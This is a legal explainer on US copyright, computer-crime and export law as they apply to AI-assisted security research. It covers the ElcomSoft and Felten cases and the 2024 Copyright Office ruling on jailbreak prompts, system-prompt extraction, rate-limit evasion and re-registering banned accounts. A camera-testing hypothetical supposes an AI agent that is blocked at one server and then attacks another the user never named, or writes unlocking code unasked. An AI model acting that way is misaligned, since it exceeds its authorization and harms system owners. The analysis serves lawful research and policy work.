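# Legal Protections and Liabilities for AI-Assisted Security Research and Reverse Engineering

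## What the law looks at when people or AI systems search for security flaws

Security research is the search for weaknesses in software, devices and networks so that people can fix them. University groups, companies and hobbyists do this work, many now with AI models that can read code and run tests. Laws against piracy, hacking and the spread of sensitive technology cover much of this research. Lawyers and officials use the phrase "good-faith security research" for testing that aims only to find or fix a flaw and is designed to avoid harm and improve safety.

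### How a flaw is found

A researcher typically starts by buying a device or downloading a program. Next, she gets past any protection on its software. Manufacturers often encrypt firmware, the program built into a device, or put it behind a password. Then she reads the software. Most products ship as machine code, which processors run but people can barely follow, so she has to reverse engineer it. This means working out how the finished product functions, for instance by translating the machine code into a more readable form.

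When her reading suggests a flaw, the researcher tests for it on a copy she controls, such as her own device on a private network. Some suspected flaws are in servers that the manufacturer runs, and she can confirm those only by testing the live system, which holds other customers' data. She then reports the flaw, publishes it, or does both. Under the custom of coordinated disclosure, she gives the manufacturer time to release a fix before publishing the details.

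An attacker takes the same steps as a researcher until the end, and even there the two overlap. The best proof that a flaw exists is a working demonstration, which an attacker could also use, and a published report reaches attackers and system owners on the same day. A rule that forbids one of the steps therefore applies to both groups, while a rule that depends on purpose requires evidence of intent. Park and Albert (2024), in *A Researcher's Guide to Some Legal Risks of Security Research*, call it "alarming" that US law does not separate research from computer crime more clearly.

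### Three bodies of law, and contracts

Copyright protects software, so copyright law also restricts breaking the locks on it. Congress passed Section 1201 of the US copyright statute in 1998 as part of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). Under the text in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Copyright Protection and Management Systems*, nobody may bypass an access control (a measure such as encryption or a password check) without the copyright owner's authority, or make or supply technology whose primary purpose is to bypass one. Breaking a lock that only prevents copying is not itself an offence, according to the Office's overview *Section 1201 of Title 17*, though the copying afterwards may be. Most courts hold that a lawful reason for wanting the software is no defence to breaking its access control.

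Computer-crime law protects machines and the data on them. The main US statute, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), dates from 1986, when about 2,000 computers were on the internet (Electronic Frontier Foundation, *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act*, 2025). The Act makes it an offence to intentionally access a computer "without authorization" or to exceed one's authorized access. It defines exceeding authorized access but not "authorization" itself. In practice, much depends on who owns the computer. Park and Albert advise that testing one's own device generally falls outside the Act, while testing somebody else's requires permission. Most US states also have their own hacking laws. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Attorney General to prioritize cases against anyone who "utilizes AI to illegally access or damage a computer without authorization", according to the law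 firm Ballard Spahr (2026).

Export controls restrict sending listed goods, software and technical information abroad, and the lists include encryption and security technology. Dozens of countries agree on a common list through the Wassenaar Arrangement and revise it every year. The controls depend more on where something is sent and how secret it is than on the testing itself, since the US rules exempt published information and ordinary fundamental research. Park and Albert found in 2024 that the US government had never enforced the encryption rules against researchers in more than two decades, although some routine research technically breaks them.

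Contracts such as licences and terms of service also often forbid reverse engineering or testing. In *The Legal Risks That Chill Good-Faith Security Research*, Pisaniello, Park and Thomas (2026) interviewed researchers, who named contracts as a risk more often than any statute.

### Liability and state of mind

Both the CFAA and Section 1201 allow the government to bring criminal charges and private parties to bring civil suits. A criminal defendant may face a fine, prison and a criminal record, while a private party can seek money or a court order to stop the activity. Under the CFAA, a private party can usually sue only after losing at least $5,000, and some courts count the cost of investigating the intrusion towards that sum. Under Section 1201, any injured person can sue and may choose fixed damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act.

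For most researchers, civil lawsuits are a more immediate danger than prosecution, because any annoyed manufacturer can threaten one. Park and Thomas (2026), in *Sticking their heads out above the parapets*, the study behind the article by Pisaniello and colleagues, interviewed 36 researchers about 130 projects and incidents, along with eight professionals who support them. Some researchers had abandoned projects. Others kept flaws to themselves for fear of the consequences, and one of them received an offer of a large sum for the undisclosed flaws. Threats took up time and money even when the legal basis was doubtful and no lawsuit followed. All the researchers had already run into legal risk, so the interviews are good evidence of how the harm happens but not of how often it does.

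Liability also depends on the defendant's mental state. The Model Penal Code, a template that most US states draw on, defines four, which Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions* lists from most to least blameworthy: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Someone who acts with purpose wants the result. Someone who acts knowingly is aware of what she is doing or of what will almost certainly follow. Someone who acts recklessly chooses to "consciously disregard" a substantial risk, a Supreme Court phrase quoted in The ALI Adviser. Someone who acts negligently fails to notice a risk that a careful person would have seen.

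Under the CFAA's damage provisions in the U.S. Code, the maximum prison sentence depends partly on the offender's state of mind. A person who sends harmful code and intends the damage faces up to ten years for a first offence with serious enough consequences. A person who breaks in intentionally and damages the system recklessly faces up to five years. The maximum is one year for someone who breaks in intentionally and causes damage and loss, with no particular state of mind required about either. All three offences require a deliberate first act. Under Section 1201, by contrast, a person can owe damages without having known of the violation, although a court may then reduce the sum to nothing. The violation is a crime only if it is wilful and for commercial or financial gain.

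A defendant's mental state is harder to judge when an AI system did the damage. Ryan Calo, co-director of the University of Washington's Tech Policy Lab, doubted that a criminal case over an AI-launched attack would succeed, because the company "would have to be at least reckless" (*Legal gray area surrounds AI models launching cyberattacks, Co-Director says*, Tech Policy Lab, 2026). He then described someone "substantially certain" that the crime would occur. That test is stricter than the Model Penal Code's recklessness standard, for which a substantial risk is enough, and a prosecutor would surely argue for the looser one. Carelessness short of recklessness is a matter for civil law. The CFAA bars claims under the Act for negligent software design, so a victim who blames a badly built model would have to rely on ordinary negligence law.

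### Four kinds of protection

Every three years, the Librarian of Congress, on the advice of the Copyright Office, decides which users to exempt from the ban on bypassing access controls for the next three years. Good-faith security research has had such an exemption since 2015. The exemption covers bypassing access controls but not supplying tools to do so, and it does not protect researchers from liability under the CFAA.

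A statutory defence is written into the law and lasts until the legislature removes it. Section 1201 has several, including one for encryption research and one for security testing with the system owner's permission, which also covers some tools. Lawyers often call these defences "permanent exemptions", which can lead people to confuse them with the exemptions that last three years. Park and Albert know of no defendant who has won a case with one of the statutory defences.

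Under the Department of Justice's 2022 charging policy for the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, federal prosecutors should decline a case if the evidence shows that the defendant did, and intended to do, good-faith security research. Under its own terms, nobody can enforce the policy in court. It does not bind state prosecutors or a company that wants to sue.

Formally, the weakest protection is a private promise, usually a company's statement that it will not take legal action against researchers who follow its rules. Lawyers call this a safe harbor. A company may pay rewards for reported flaws without making this promise. Unlike the charging policy, a promise that includes permission to test provides the authorization without which access would be an offence. That permission covers only systems the company has the right to let others access.

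### AI as target, tool and actor

AI has three roles in security research. It is the target when a researcher examines an AI system, for example to test whether its safeguards hold. HackerOne's *A Partial Victory for AI Researchers* describes how the company, which runs reward programmes for reported flaws, asked for a wider copyright exemption to cover such work and in 2024 did not get all it wanted.

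When a person uses an AI model as a tool to study something else, the law looks first at the person's own acts and intentions. But the model runs on the provider's computers, so it is not obvious whether the person or the provider "accesses" the system under test. A commentary in JOLT Digest, a Harvard law journal's online publication, argues that a provider whose agent follows the user's directions should presumptively have the same authorization as the user.

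AI is an actor when it does something no person asked for. The law firm Alston & Bird (2026) notes that a human who knowingly broke into another organization through an unknown flaw would have committed a crime, but that it is harder to say whether a crime occurred when an autonomous agent did it. The CFAA's definition of a "person" covers individuals, companies, governments and any "legal or other entity". An AI model doesn't clearly fit this definition, so a prosecutor has to find a human or a company with the required state of mind.

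The line between AI as a tool and AI as an actor is blurred. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), which deals with civil liability for harm, places "collaborative planning" between pure tool use and autonomous drift. This category covers cases where the user and the system arrive at the harmful course together.

Four parties may be liable for what happens. The user gives the instructions, and the developer trained the model. The operator, which may be the developer or a separate firm, runs the product through which the model acts. The owner of the tested system is usually the victim and the likely plaintiff, but can breach a contract with the manufacturer by letting a friend test a device.

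Of these, the developer is the hardest to charge as an accomplice, because an accomplice must act with the purpose of furthering the crime. Just Security's *Artificial Guilt* compares two older cases. Prosecutors convicted executives of Backpage, a classifieds site whose staff edited prostitution ads to help them escape detection. They dropped their case against FedEx, which had carried parcels for illegal online pharmacies on the same terms as for other customers. A general-purpose model looks more like FedEx, while a model tuned and sold for breaking into computers would look more like Backpage.

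### One camera, six steps

Suppose a researcher owns a home camera and asks a hosted AI model, one that runs on its provider's computers, to examine the firmware and then test the maker's server. Using AI to examine the firmware is now ordinary practice. In *TP-Link Tapo C200* (2025), Margaritelli described using AI to help study a type of camera he owned. He reported his findings to the maker in July 2025, and the maker published its advisory that December, according to CyberInsider.

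Because she bought the camera, she acquired it lawfully, which matters for the copyright exemption, and she is safe under the CFAA. But if she installs the maker's app and clicks "I agree", she may have accepted a contract that forbids the rest of the project.

Section 1201 may apply to accessing the firmware if the maker has encrypted it. If the model bypasses the encryption, the ban on tools may also apply, depending partly on what the developer or operator designed the service to do.

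When she uploads the firmware for the model to read, she makes a copy, so ordinary copyright law and its fair-use defence apply. Having the model read it doesn't bypass any further protections. The upload may breach the maker's licence, and she must also keep to the model provider's terms.

Testing her own camera on her own network raises little beyond contract.

The maker's server belongs to someone else, so the CFAA applies. The outcome depends on whether the maker has given permission, whether that permission covers this server, and whether it extends to a model acting on the researcher's behalf. The model's commands come from the AI provider's computers. If the model is blocked at the server she named and moves on to one she never mentioned, it is acting on its own rather than as her tool, and what happened no longer matches what she intended.

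Her legal risk does not end when she reports the flaw. If she publishes a program that unlocks the firmware, it may fall under the ban on tools for breaking digital locks. If she sends unpublished technical details to a colleague abroad, they may fall under export control. She may well have broken a digital lock and clicked through a licence, and EFF advises people who have done either to talk to a lawyer before reporting a flaw.

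### Four questions for every case

1. What triggers the rule? It may be an act (bypassing a lock), a tool (supplying the means to do so), a purpose (research or extortion) or a person (someone without permission, or of the wrong nationality).
2. Who decides? A legislature, a court, an agency, a prosecutor or a company may have the say, and the researcher may learn the answer before she starts or only after someone has sued her.
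3. Who is protected? Cover for the researcher need not extend to the company whose model she used, or to a colleague who supplied a tool.
4. How easily can the rule change? Amending a statute takes an act of Congress, and the copyright exemption comes up for decision every three years. The Department of Justice can rewrite its policy, and a company its terms, without asking anyone. Pisaniello and colleagues found researchers unsure whether recent improvements would last, because so many rest on informal decisions and guidance that binds nobody.

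## The ElcomSoft prosecution and the ban on tools that break digital locks

The law treats the camera researcher's decryption of her firmware separately from the tools she uses. Section 1201 has one ban on an act and two on dealing in tools.

The ban on the act of circumvention protects only access controls. A measure counts as an access control if, in its ordinary operation, it requires some information or process to gain access to the work. The definition sets no minimum strength.

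One ban covers tools for defeating access controls, and the other covers tools for defeating copy controls, which limit what people can do with a work they can already open. Under either ban, a tool is prohibited if its maker designed it primarily for circumvention, if it has only limited commercially significant uses apart from circumvention, or if someone markets it for circumvention. Both bans also cover services, components and parts, and they apply to anyone who makes, imports, offers or provides a banned item. Oddly, a person may lawfully break a copy control even though nobody may sell her a tool to do it.

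In a civil case, the fixed damages apply to each device, offer or performance of a service, and a court may triple the award against someone who breaks the law again within three years of a judgment. It may also order the offending product altered or destroyed. A wilful violation for gain carries up to five years in prison and a fine of up to $500,000, and both maximums double for a repeat offence.

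### Exceptions that rarely fit security research

The text published by the U.S. Copyright Office includes three permanent exceptions for technical research. The first is for interoperability, the ability of programs to exchange and use each other's information. A person with a lawful copy of a program may break its lock to learn what her own, independently written program needs to work with it. She may also build tools for this and share them. But interoperability must be her sole purpose, so a search for security flaws doesn't qualify.

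The exception for encryption research covers the study of flaws in encryption applied to copyrighted works. The researcher must have obtained her copy lawfully, must need to break the lock for her research, and must have tried in good faith to get permission first. A court also considers her training or employment, whether she told the copyright owner what she found, and whether the way she published it advanced knowledge or helped infringers. She may give her tools only to collaborators, including those who check her results. The exception does not cover getting past a simple password check, because it applies only to encryption.

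The security-testing exception requires the owner's permission, which the camera researcher can give herself. Her difficulty is that a court would also consider whether she used the results solely to promote the owner's security or shared them directly with the developer, and a conference talk fits neither description well. The exception also allows tools made solely for such testing, provided that they do not "otherwise violate" the ban on access-control tools, a condition that nearly cancels the allowance.

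The exceptions for encryption research and security testing don't apply if the researcher infringes copyright or breaks another law, such as the CFAA. Neither exception allows tools that defeat copy controls, and the temporary exemptions don't cover any tools.

### The e-book program

Dmitry Sklyarov, a Russian programmer, came to Las Vegas in July 2001 to speak about the security of electronic books at Defcon, a hacker conference. FBI agents arrested him on 16 July. The court first held him without bail, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *DoJ Press Release on Sklyarov Prosecution* (2001), and released him in August.

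His employer, the Moscow company ElcomSoft, sold a program called the Advanced eBook Processor for about $99. Publishers who used Adobe's e-book format could stop buyers from copying a book, printing it, moving it to another computer or having it read aloud. The program removed those restrictions. According to InternetNews' *ElcomSoft Jury to Hear Final Arguments*, Sklyarov testified that he had written about four-fifths of the program as part of his dissertation, and that one aim was to show the weaknesses of Adobe's format.

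A grand jury indicted Sklyarov and ElcomSoft on five counts: one of conspiracy, two based on the program's design and two based on its marketing. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Sklyarov & Elcomsoft Charged* (2001) described it as the first indictment under the DMCA. The design and marketing counts all relied on the ban on tools that defeat copy controls, and none of the five counts concerned the talk. Sklyarov faced up to 25 years in prison. Adobe had urged prosecutors to let him go, and they later dropped his charges in return for his testimony.

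ElcomSoft then tried to have the case dismissed. It argued that a US court had no jurisdiction over a Russian company, but Judge Ronald Whyte, in *Order Denying Defendants' Motion to Dismiss Indictment* (2002), pointed out that the company had sold the program to US buyers from a server in the United States. ElcomSoft also argued that Congress meant to ban only tools for infringement, since the buyer of an e-book may lawfully remove its restrictions to make fair use of it. In *United States v. Elcom Ltd* (2002), Whyte agreed that the buyer may do so but held that selling the tool was still illegal. He called this "part of the sacrifice Congress was willing to make" to prevent piracy. He also accepted that computer code is speech, but found that Congress had banned these programs for what they do rather than for any idea they express, so the law faced a more lenient constitutional test, which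 it passed.

After these rulings, little remained in dispute except the company's state of mind. Both sides agreed that ElcomSoft had sold software designed to break copy protection, according to a CNET report that Reinhold passed on to a mailing list in *ElcomSoft verdict*. Whyte told the jurors that they could convict only if the company's representatives knew their actions were illegal and intended to break the law. On 17 December 2002 the jury acquitted ElcomSoft on every count.

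According to Out-Law News' *Jury acquits Russian developers in landmark copyright case*, the foreman said the jurors had found the DMCA confusing and could believe that Russian executives had not fully understood it. The evidence on what ElcomSoft did after Adobe complained was mixed. Prosecution witnesses said the company merely posted a notice against illegal use. An employee of the firm that resold the program testified that ElcomSoft's president had asked for sales to stop within the five days Adobe allowed. ElcomSoft had sold only 25 copies.

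A lawyer quoted in EFF's *Jury Acquits Elcomsoft in eBook Copyright Case* (2002) took the verdict as a message to prosecutors who want to jail toolmakers. CITP's *ElcomSoft Acquitted* (2002), a post on a Princeton technology policy blog, warned against reading much into the verdict because it depended on what the company knew about the law. The jury instruction supports CITP's reading, although the foreman also said that the jurors had trouble with how few rights e-book buyers had. An acquittal sets no precedent, but other judges can still follow Whyte's interpretation of the tool ban. A company with its own copyright lawyers could hardly claim today, as ElcomSoft did, that it was confused about the law.

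### The threat to Edward Felten

Three months before Sklyarov's arrest, the music industry used the same law against academics. The Secure Digital Music Initiative, an industry group, had invited the public to break several technologies for protecting music, including watermarks, which are marks hidden in a recording. A team led by the Princeton computer scientist Edward Felten took part and wrote a paper on the results.

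On 9 April 2001 Felten received a letter from Oppenheim, a lawyer who worked for both the initiative and the Recording Industry Association of America. In *RIAA/SDMI Legal Threat Letter*, Oppenheim (2001) accepted that the team seemed to want to do scientific research, but warned that publication could expose them to action under the DMCA. The contest's click-through agreement waived such claims only for the contest itself. Oppenheim sent copies of the letter to the conference's programme chair, a Navy commander and two Princeton officials. Felten withdrew the paper on 26 April and told the conference that he did so because of the threat of a lawsuit (Felten, 2001).

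The researchers sued in June for a ruling that they could publish. The industry association denied that it would have sued, and the government argued that the threat was not credible. A federal court dismissed the case that November. According to EFF's *Security Researchers Drop Scientific Censorship Case* (2002), the team did not appeal, citing assurances that included a government filing that said the Act did not apply to "scientists attempting to study access control technologies."

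So no court decided whether a research paper can be a banned tool. The theory was weak, since a paper describing a flaw is very different from a product, but it had already kept the Felten paper out of one conference. Declarations collected in EFF's *Felten, et al., v. RIAA, et al* show that others held back too. Niels Ferguson, a Dutch cryptographer, withheld the details of severe flaws he had found in a video protection system because he sometimes travelled to the United States.

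### Whether the lock must protect against infringement

Courts disagree about whether Section 1201 applies when breaking an access control has nothing to do with copyright infringement. In *Chamberlain v. Skylink* (2004), a maker of garage door openers sued a company whose cheaper remote control bypassed a code check in the opener's software. The customers owned their doors and copied nothing. The Federal Circuit ruled for the remote's seller, requiring a reasonable relationship between the access and infringement. It feared that otherwise any manufacturer could add a trivial lock to a product and control how buyers used it.

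The Ninth Circuit took the opposite view in *MDY v. Blizzard* (2010). MDY sold a program that played the early levels of the game World of Warcraft for the user and evaded Blizzard's system for detecting such programs. The judges noted that the ban on tools for breaking copy controls refers to measures protecting "a right of a copyright owner", while the ban on tools for breaking access controls refers only to measures controlling access to a protected work. They concluded from this difference that copyright owners have a separate right to prevent the breaking of access controls, whether or not infringement follows.

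*MDY* has the stronger argument on the text, and *Chamberlain* has the stronger one on the consequences. The difference is large for security researchers, because somebody who decrypts her own camera's firmware to look for flaws may infringe nothing and could win under *Chamberlain* without needing an exception. But the Federal Circuit mainly hears patent appeals, and its reading of copyright law does not bind the other circuits. The Ninth Circuit covers California, where many of the manufacturers who might sue and several of the largest AI companies are based.

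*MDY* did limit liability in one way. According to Chambers (2026), the court found a violation only for the parts of the game that players could not reach without passing the detection system. A measure that blocks one route but leaves another open does not "effectively" control access. By the same reasoning, encrypting the firmware on a camera's chip may not count as an effective control if the maker also publishes it unencrypted.

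### The First Amendment challenge

In 2016 EFF brought *Green v. Department of Justice* for Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, and Andrew Huang, an engineer. Green wanted to publish a book on security research that included code for bypassing access controls. Huang wanted to sell a device that would let people edit protected high-definition video. They argued that Section 1201 violated their right to free speech.

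In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block enforcement while the case went on. The government had conceded that Green's book would not break the law, so he had no reason to fear prosecution for it. The judges reasoned about Huang's device much as Whyte had, finding that code is speech but that the Act targets what code does to locks and would probably survive the more lenient test. In 2024 the same court rejected the broader claim that the whole scheme was invalid because it blocked too much fair use and made people ask officials for permission to speak.

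Felten's and Green's experiences suggest that a written explanation of a weakness is fairly safe, if only because the government has twice declined to defend a ban on one. Researchers have no such assurance about working code, and AI models produce both explanations and code.

### Is an AI model a circumvention tool?

The tool could be the model itself, the product through which a company offers it, or a script the model writes for one user, and the ban applies differently to each.

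Under the design test, circumvention is not the primary purpose of general models, however good they are at it, because developers train them for almost any work with text and code. An agent that a company builds to extract protected firmware comes much closer to meeting the test. So does a single unlocking feature inside a broader product, because the ban also covers a "component, or part". A script that decrypts one manufacturer's firmware clearly meets the test because it has no other purpose.

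It is less clear who is liable for the script. The researcher asked for it, and the company's model wrote and delivered it. The company would compare itself to the maker of a programming tool, and a plaintiff would reply that the company had "provided" the script. The researcher can point out that the list of banned acts ends with "or otherwise traffic in", which suggests dealing with other people rather than writing something for one's own use. That argument fails once she posts the script online. If she asked only for a general examination and the agent wrote unlocking code on its own, no person had the purpose of breaking a lock, though a court could infer that purpose from what the code does.

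General models also pass the test of other commercial uses, since their customers mostly want them for tasks such as drafting and ordinary programming. A specialised reverse-engineering model is less likely to pass. Searching open-source code for flaws would count as another use, because there is no lock to break. Finding flaws in firmware after decrypting it probably would not count, if other judges follow Whyte in treating the user's lawful reason as irrelevant.

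The marketing test poses the greatest legal risk for a general-purpose model because it applies regardless of the model's design or other uses. A company could be liable for advertising its model as a way past firmware encryption. It could also be liable for a reseller's claim if the two were acting in concert and the company knew about the claim. A plaintiff would certainly quote a safety evaluation reporting that a model can defeat such encryption, even though the evaluation is not an advertisement.

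Under the statute's wording, a general model offered for general use is probably not a circumvention tool. The company's legal risk comes from specialised products, individual scripts and its own publicity, and that risk could still be large. If a court treated each unlocking script as a separate performance of a service, 10,000 scripts could cost the company between $2 million and $25 million, even if it knew of none of them. Criminal liability is much less likely, because a prosecutor would have to prove wilfulness, as in ElcomSoft's trial.

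Recent lawsuits against AI companies under Section 1201 have centred on how they collect data. Chambers counted more than twenty suits by May 2026 over the automated downloading of YouTube videos and other web data. *Judge Saylor Grants 1st Motion to Amend Complaint in UMG v Suno* (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026) describes a case in which record companies accuse the music generator Suno of using someone else's tool to get past YouTube's protections. They do not allege that Suno's model is itself such a tool.

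The case most relevant to code-writing models is *Yout v. RIAA*, about a company whose software saves audio and video from YouTube. In 2022 a trial court refused to declare the software lawful. It found that YouTube has an access control, partly because the site shows no download button, even though anyone can watch the videos. Yout appealed, and the appeal was still pending in May 2026. The code-hosting company GitHub warned that the same reasoning could undermine ad blockers and screen readers, according to Authors Alliance's *Suno, Yout, Perplexity AI and §1201* (2025). Models write such code every day, so a win for the record industry would make many more of their outputs possible circumvention tools.

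Other judges have read the law more narrowly. In December 2025 a court dismissed a claim that OpenAI had circumvented robots.txt, a file that asks automated visitors to stay away. In the passage reproduced by the lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), the court treated such files as mere requests. In July 2026 a judge dismissed Google's suit against SerpApi, a company that copies and resells search results, because Google had not plausibly alleged that its anti-scraping system operated with the authority of the copyright owners whose content appeared in the results (Law360, *Google's Copyright Claims Over Scraping Tossed, For Now*). She dismissed the rest of the suit in November (Novaknown, *Judge Throws Out Google's Scraping Suit Against SerpApi a Second Time*, 2026). Reddit's similar suit against SerpApi and the AI search company Perplexity was continuing in October, and Stoltz argued in *Anti-Circumvention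 Laws Raise the Cost of Knowledge* (2026) that this suit threatens research on the open web. The Google ruling will rarely help someone studying a device, because the device's maker usually owns the copyright in at least part of the firmware.

AI may also change what counts as a digital lock. In 2007 a court held that a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to tell people from programs, was an access control because it prevented automated access. Chambers doubts that courts will keep ruling this way now that AI agents can solve such puzzles more readily. That doubt may be misplaced for encryption, because the statute defines a lock by how it works in ordinary use, not by how hard it is to defeat. Firmware that a model can decrypt in an afternoon still needs a key in ordinary use, so its encryption would remain legally protected.

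## The refused copyright exemption for AI research

The permanent exceptions to Section 1201 fit security research badly, so a researcher who needs to break a digital lock usually relies on a temporary exemption. In the round that ended in 2024, researchers and security companies asked for a similar exemption to study bias and other harmful behaviour in AI systems. The Copyright Office advised against it, largely because it thought the research probably did not violate Section 1201. The Librarian of Congress followed that advice.

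### How the rulemaking works

Congress created the rulemaking because a House committee feared that a flat ban on circumvention would stop people from using copyrighted works lawfully. The number of exemptions has grown from two in the first round, in 2000, to more than two dozen in the 2024 round.

A round takes more than a year. It opens with petitions, which need only a short, plain description of the activity, according to the U.S. Copyright Office. The Office sorts the requests for new or wider exemptions into classes. Supporters file evidence, opponents respond, supporters reply, and the Office holds hearings. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the Office, consults the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the Commerce Department, and sends a recommendation to the Librarian, who issues the three-year exemptions. Since 2018 the Office has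 had a quick procedure for renewing an exemption without changing its wording if nobody offers serious evidence against it.

The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024), the Register's recommendation for that year's round, sets out four requirements for a new exemption. The class must include some copyrighted works. The planned use must be likely to be lawful under copyright law, and the Register gives no benefit of the doubt where fair use is unsettled. The problem must come from the ban on circumvention, not from market trends or a company's decisions. Finally, the ban must already be harming users or be likely to do so within three years, and the Register weighs that harm against the damage an exemption might do to the market for the works.

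Petitioners bear the burden of proving that harm is more likely than not, and "mere inconveniences" do not count. Even a successful petitioner gets only limited relief, because the Librarian cannot exempt the supply of tools or release anyone from a contract or another statute.

### The security-research exemption since 2015

The first version of the security-research exemption, in 2015, covered only lawfully acquired consumer devices (including voting machines), motor vehicles, and medical implants and their monitors that no patient was using. The research had to take place in a controlled environment and break no other law. The exemption was delayed by a year for everything except voting machines.

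In 2018 the Librarian removed the list of devices and the word "controlled", and extended the exemption to computers and networks that belong to someone else, if their owner or operator authorizes the research. In 2021 the Librarian dropped the condition that the research break no other law, under which a researcher who breached an unrelated statute could lose the exemption as well. Under the current text, the exemption is no defence under other laws, such as the CFAA. The Librarian renewed this wording in 2024.

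The camera researcher acquired her device lawfully and can meet the current temporary exemption's conditions for work on it. Her sole purpose must be good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw, and she must design the work to avoid harm to the public. She must use what she learns primarily to promote the security or safety of such devices or their users, and must not handle it in a way that helps infringers. A conference talk fits these terms far better than it fits the permanent exception for security testing. She would need the maker's authorization to work on its server. Like every temporary exemption, this one would not protect her if she supplied her decryption program to others.

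### What the AI petitioners wanted

Jonathan Weiss filed the petition that became Class 4, asking for permission to circumvent access controls on generative AI models solely to research bias. HackerOne, the Hacking Policy Council (an industry coalition that works on security-research law) and the advocacy firm OpenPolicy asked to extend it to research on other harmful outputs, such as sexual imagery, synthetic content and copyright infringement. They first called this "alignment" research, then adopted the broader term "trustworthiness" research at the suggestion of academics who supported them. They argued that the existing exemption might not help because a model that discriminates by race does not obviously have a security flaw.

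The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to stress the value of such research. The NTIA went further and supported an exemption.

The opponents were ACT | The App Association, the two bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs, and a coalition of copyright owners called Joint Creators II. They feared that an exemption for any device running AI would soon extend to disc players and televisions. They also argued that the petitioners had not identified a single digital lock and the companies' terms of use were the real obstacle. A lawyer for Joint Creators II pointed out that the Office could not protect researchers from claims for breach of contract.

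The Register accepted much of the opponents' argument about evidence. Almost all the examples involved hosted services such as ChatGPT and the image generator Midjourney, so she considered an exemption only for generative AI systems that run on a provider's computers. She found that the research was probably lawful under copyright law. If any of the copying needed an excuse, all four factors courts weigh in deciding fair use would favour the researchers, but the petition failed on causation.

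### Accounts, rate limits and jailbreak prompts

A login is a classic access control because the user has to supply a credential, such as a password, to get in. The Register noted that hacking a login system could violate Section 1201, but nobody had proposed to do that. Researchers whom a company had banned were opening new accounts with a different credit card and phone number, or borrowing a colleague's account. Most district courts have held that entering valid credentials is not circumvention, even if the person had no right to use them, because the login system has worked as intended. The Register adopted that view but added that she was not approving the conduct.

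Rate limits cap the number of requests a user can send in a given time. The Register did not consider them access controls, because they make the user wait but do not require the user to supply anything. Researchers described two ways of dealing with them. One was to program increasingly long pauses after each refusal, which OpenAI's documentation recommended and the Register regarded as compliance. The other was to keep changing the network address the requests came from. On this method she relied on *Couponcabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 decision about a website that blocked traffic from certain cloud and internet providers. The court held that the block did not effectively control access because the defendants could still get in through other providers. The Register described the evidence on changing addresses as thin.

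The hardest question concerned the safeguards that stop a model from giving harmful answers. Companies filter what goes into a model and what comes out, add hidden instructions to the user's prompt, and train the model itself to refuse. Researchers try to get past these safeguards with "jailbreak" prompts, for example by disguising a forbidden question as part of a role-play. The Register gave two reasons why Section 1201 does not apply to jailbreaking. First, the safeguards do not require a key or a process to gain access, since a "near infinite variety of prompts" will get past them. Second, the system handles a jailbreak prompt like any other prompt, so the prompt may defeat the purpose of a safeguard without disabling it.

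Her evidence showed that the line between permitted and forbidden prompts is blurred. In one study, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing content even though the researchers did not try to evade them. She applied similar reasoning to fine-tuning, in which users train a model further on their own data. Fine-tuning can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards, and it would be odd to call those safeguards a lock if ordinary customers can remove them without noticing.

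The NTIA agreed with the Register about accounts and rate limits but not about every jailbreak. In its opinion, a researcher circumvents an access control if their prompt makes a model reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions that the company has trained it not to disclose. The example is a good one because the system prompt may itself be a copyrighted work. But the statute describes a measure that lets people in when they apply the right information with the owner's authority, and a model trained to withhold its instructions from every user provides no such way to get access. The Register did not discuss the example in detail, and said only that jailbreak prompts as the record described them were unlikely to count as circumvention.

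### What stopped the researchers

The Register found that the obstacles were real but that Section 1201 had not created them. *Masterkey*, a study that tested jailbreak prompts on several chatbots, left the Chinese company Baidu's chatbot out of its main experiment because repeated attempts led to account suspension. It did not say that the researchers had wanted to get around the suspension but held back for fear of the law. Midjourney twice banned the co-author of an article on how its images copied existing works. He opened two more accounts, lost those as well without a refund, and completed the project anyway. There was no sign that Midjourney had threatened him with a claim under Section 1201.

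From this she concluded that the companies' control over their own services was holding the research back, and that an exemption would not change that. A paper the petitioners cited supported her, acknowledging that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions.

Supporters also argued that the fear of liability was itself a harm, and the NTIA accepted academics' statements that it was. The Register wanted at least one example of a project that someone had abandoned because of Section 1201, and found none. That standard is hard to meet, since researchers who drop a project for legal reasons have little reason to publicise it. Park and Thomas later documented abandoned security projects through interviews, which suggests that such evidence can be found by looking for it. However, contracts came up in the interviews more often than any statute, which favours the Register on the question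 of why researchers abandon projects.

To win an exemption, the petitioners also had to make the awkward argument that their own methods were probably illegal without one. The Register warned that granting an unnecessary exemption could imply that similar conduct outside it was a violation.

### How much the researchers gained

IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) reported the outcome as a denial, whereas HackerOne called it a partial victory. HackerOne had a point, because an exemption would have covered only the act of circumvention, and only for three years. If Section 1201 does not apply to jailbreak prompts at all, a person who publishes a collection of them, or software that generates them, is not dealing in circumvention tools either. No exemption could have given researchers that protection. An AI company that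 sued a researcher under Section 1201 would also have to explain why the government's copyright experts were wrong.

Still, the Register's reading does not bind a court, and she tied many of her findings to the record before her. The companies can also close accounts and sue for breach of contract, and her reading does not settle whether a banned user who returns under a new name has "authorization" under the CFAA.

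The largest gap concerns research that does involve bypassing access controls. Suppose a researcher decrypts an AI model inside an app on her own phone. The 2015 exemption and its successors protect her if she is looking for a security flaw, but probably not if she is testing whether the model treats applicants of different races differently, even though she bypasses the same encryption. Whether copyright protects AI models at all is unsettled, but it does protect most of the software around them.

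The NTIA had anticipated this problem. It asked the Register, if she refused the new exemption, to read "security flaw or vulnerability" in the existing security exemption broadly enough to include discriminatory outputs. She declined, saying that nobody had petitioned to expand that exemption and that it was not clear the evidence would have justified doing so. An expansion would not have helped with hosted services, because the security exemption requires either a lawfully acquired device or the operator's authorization.

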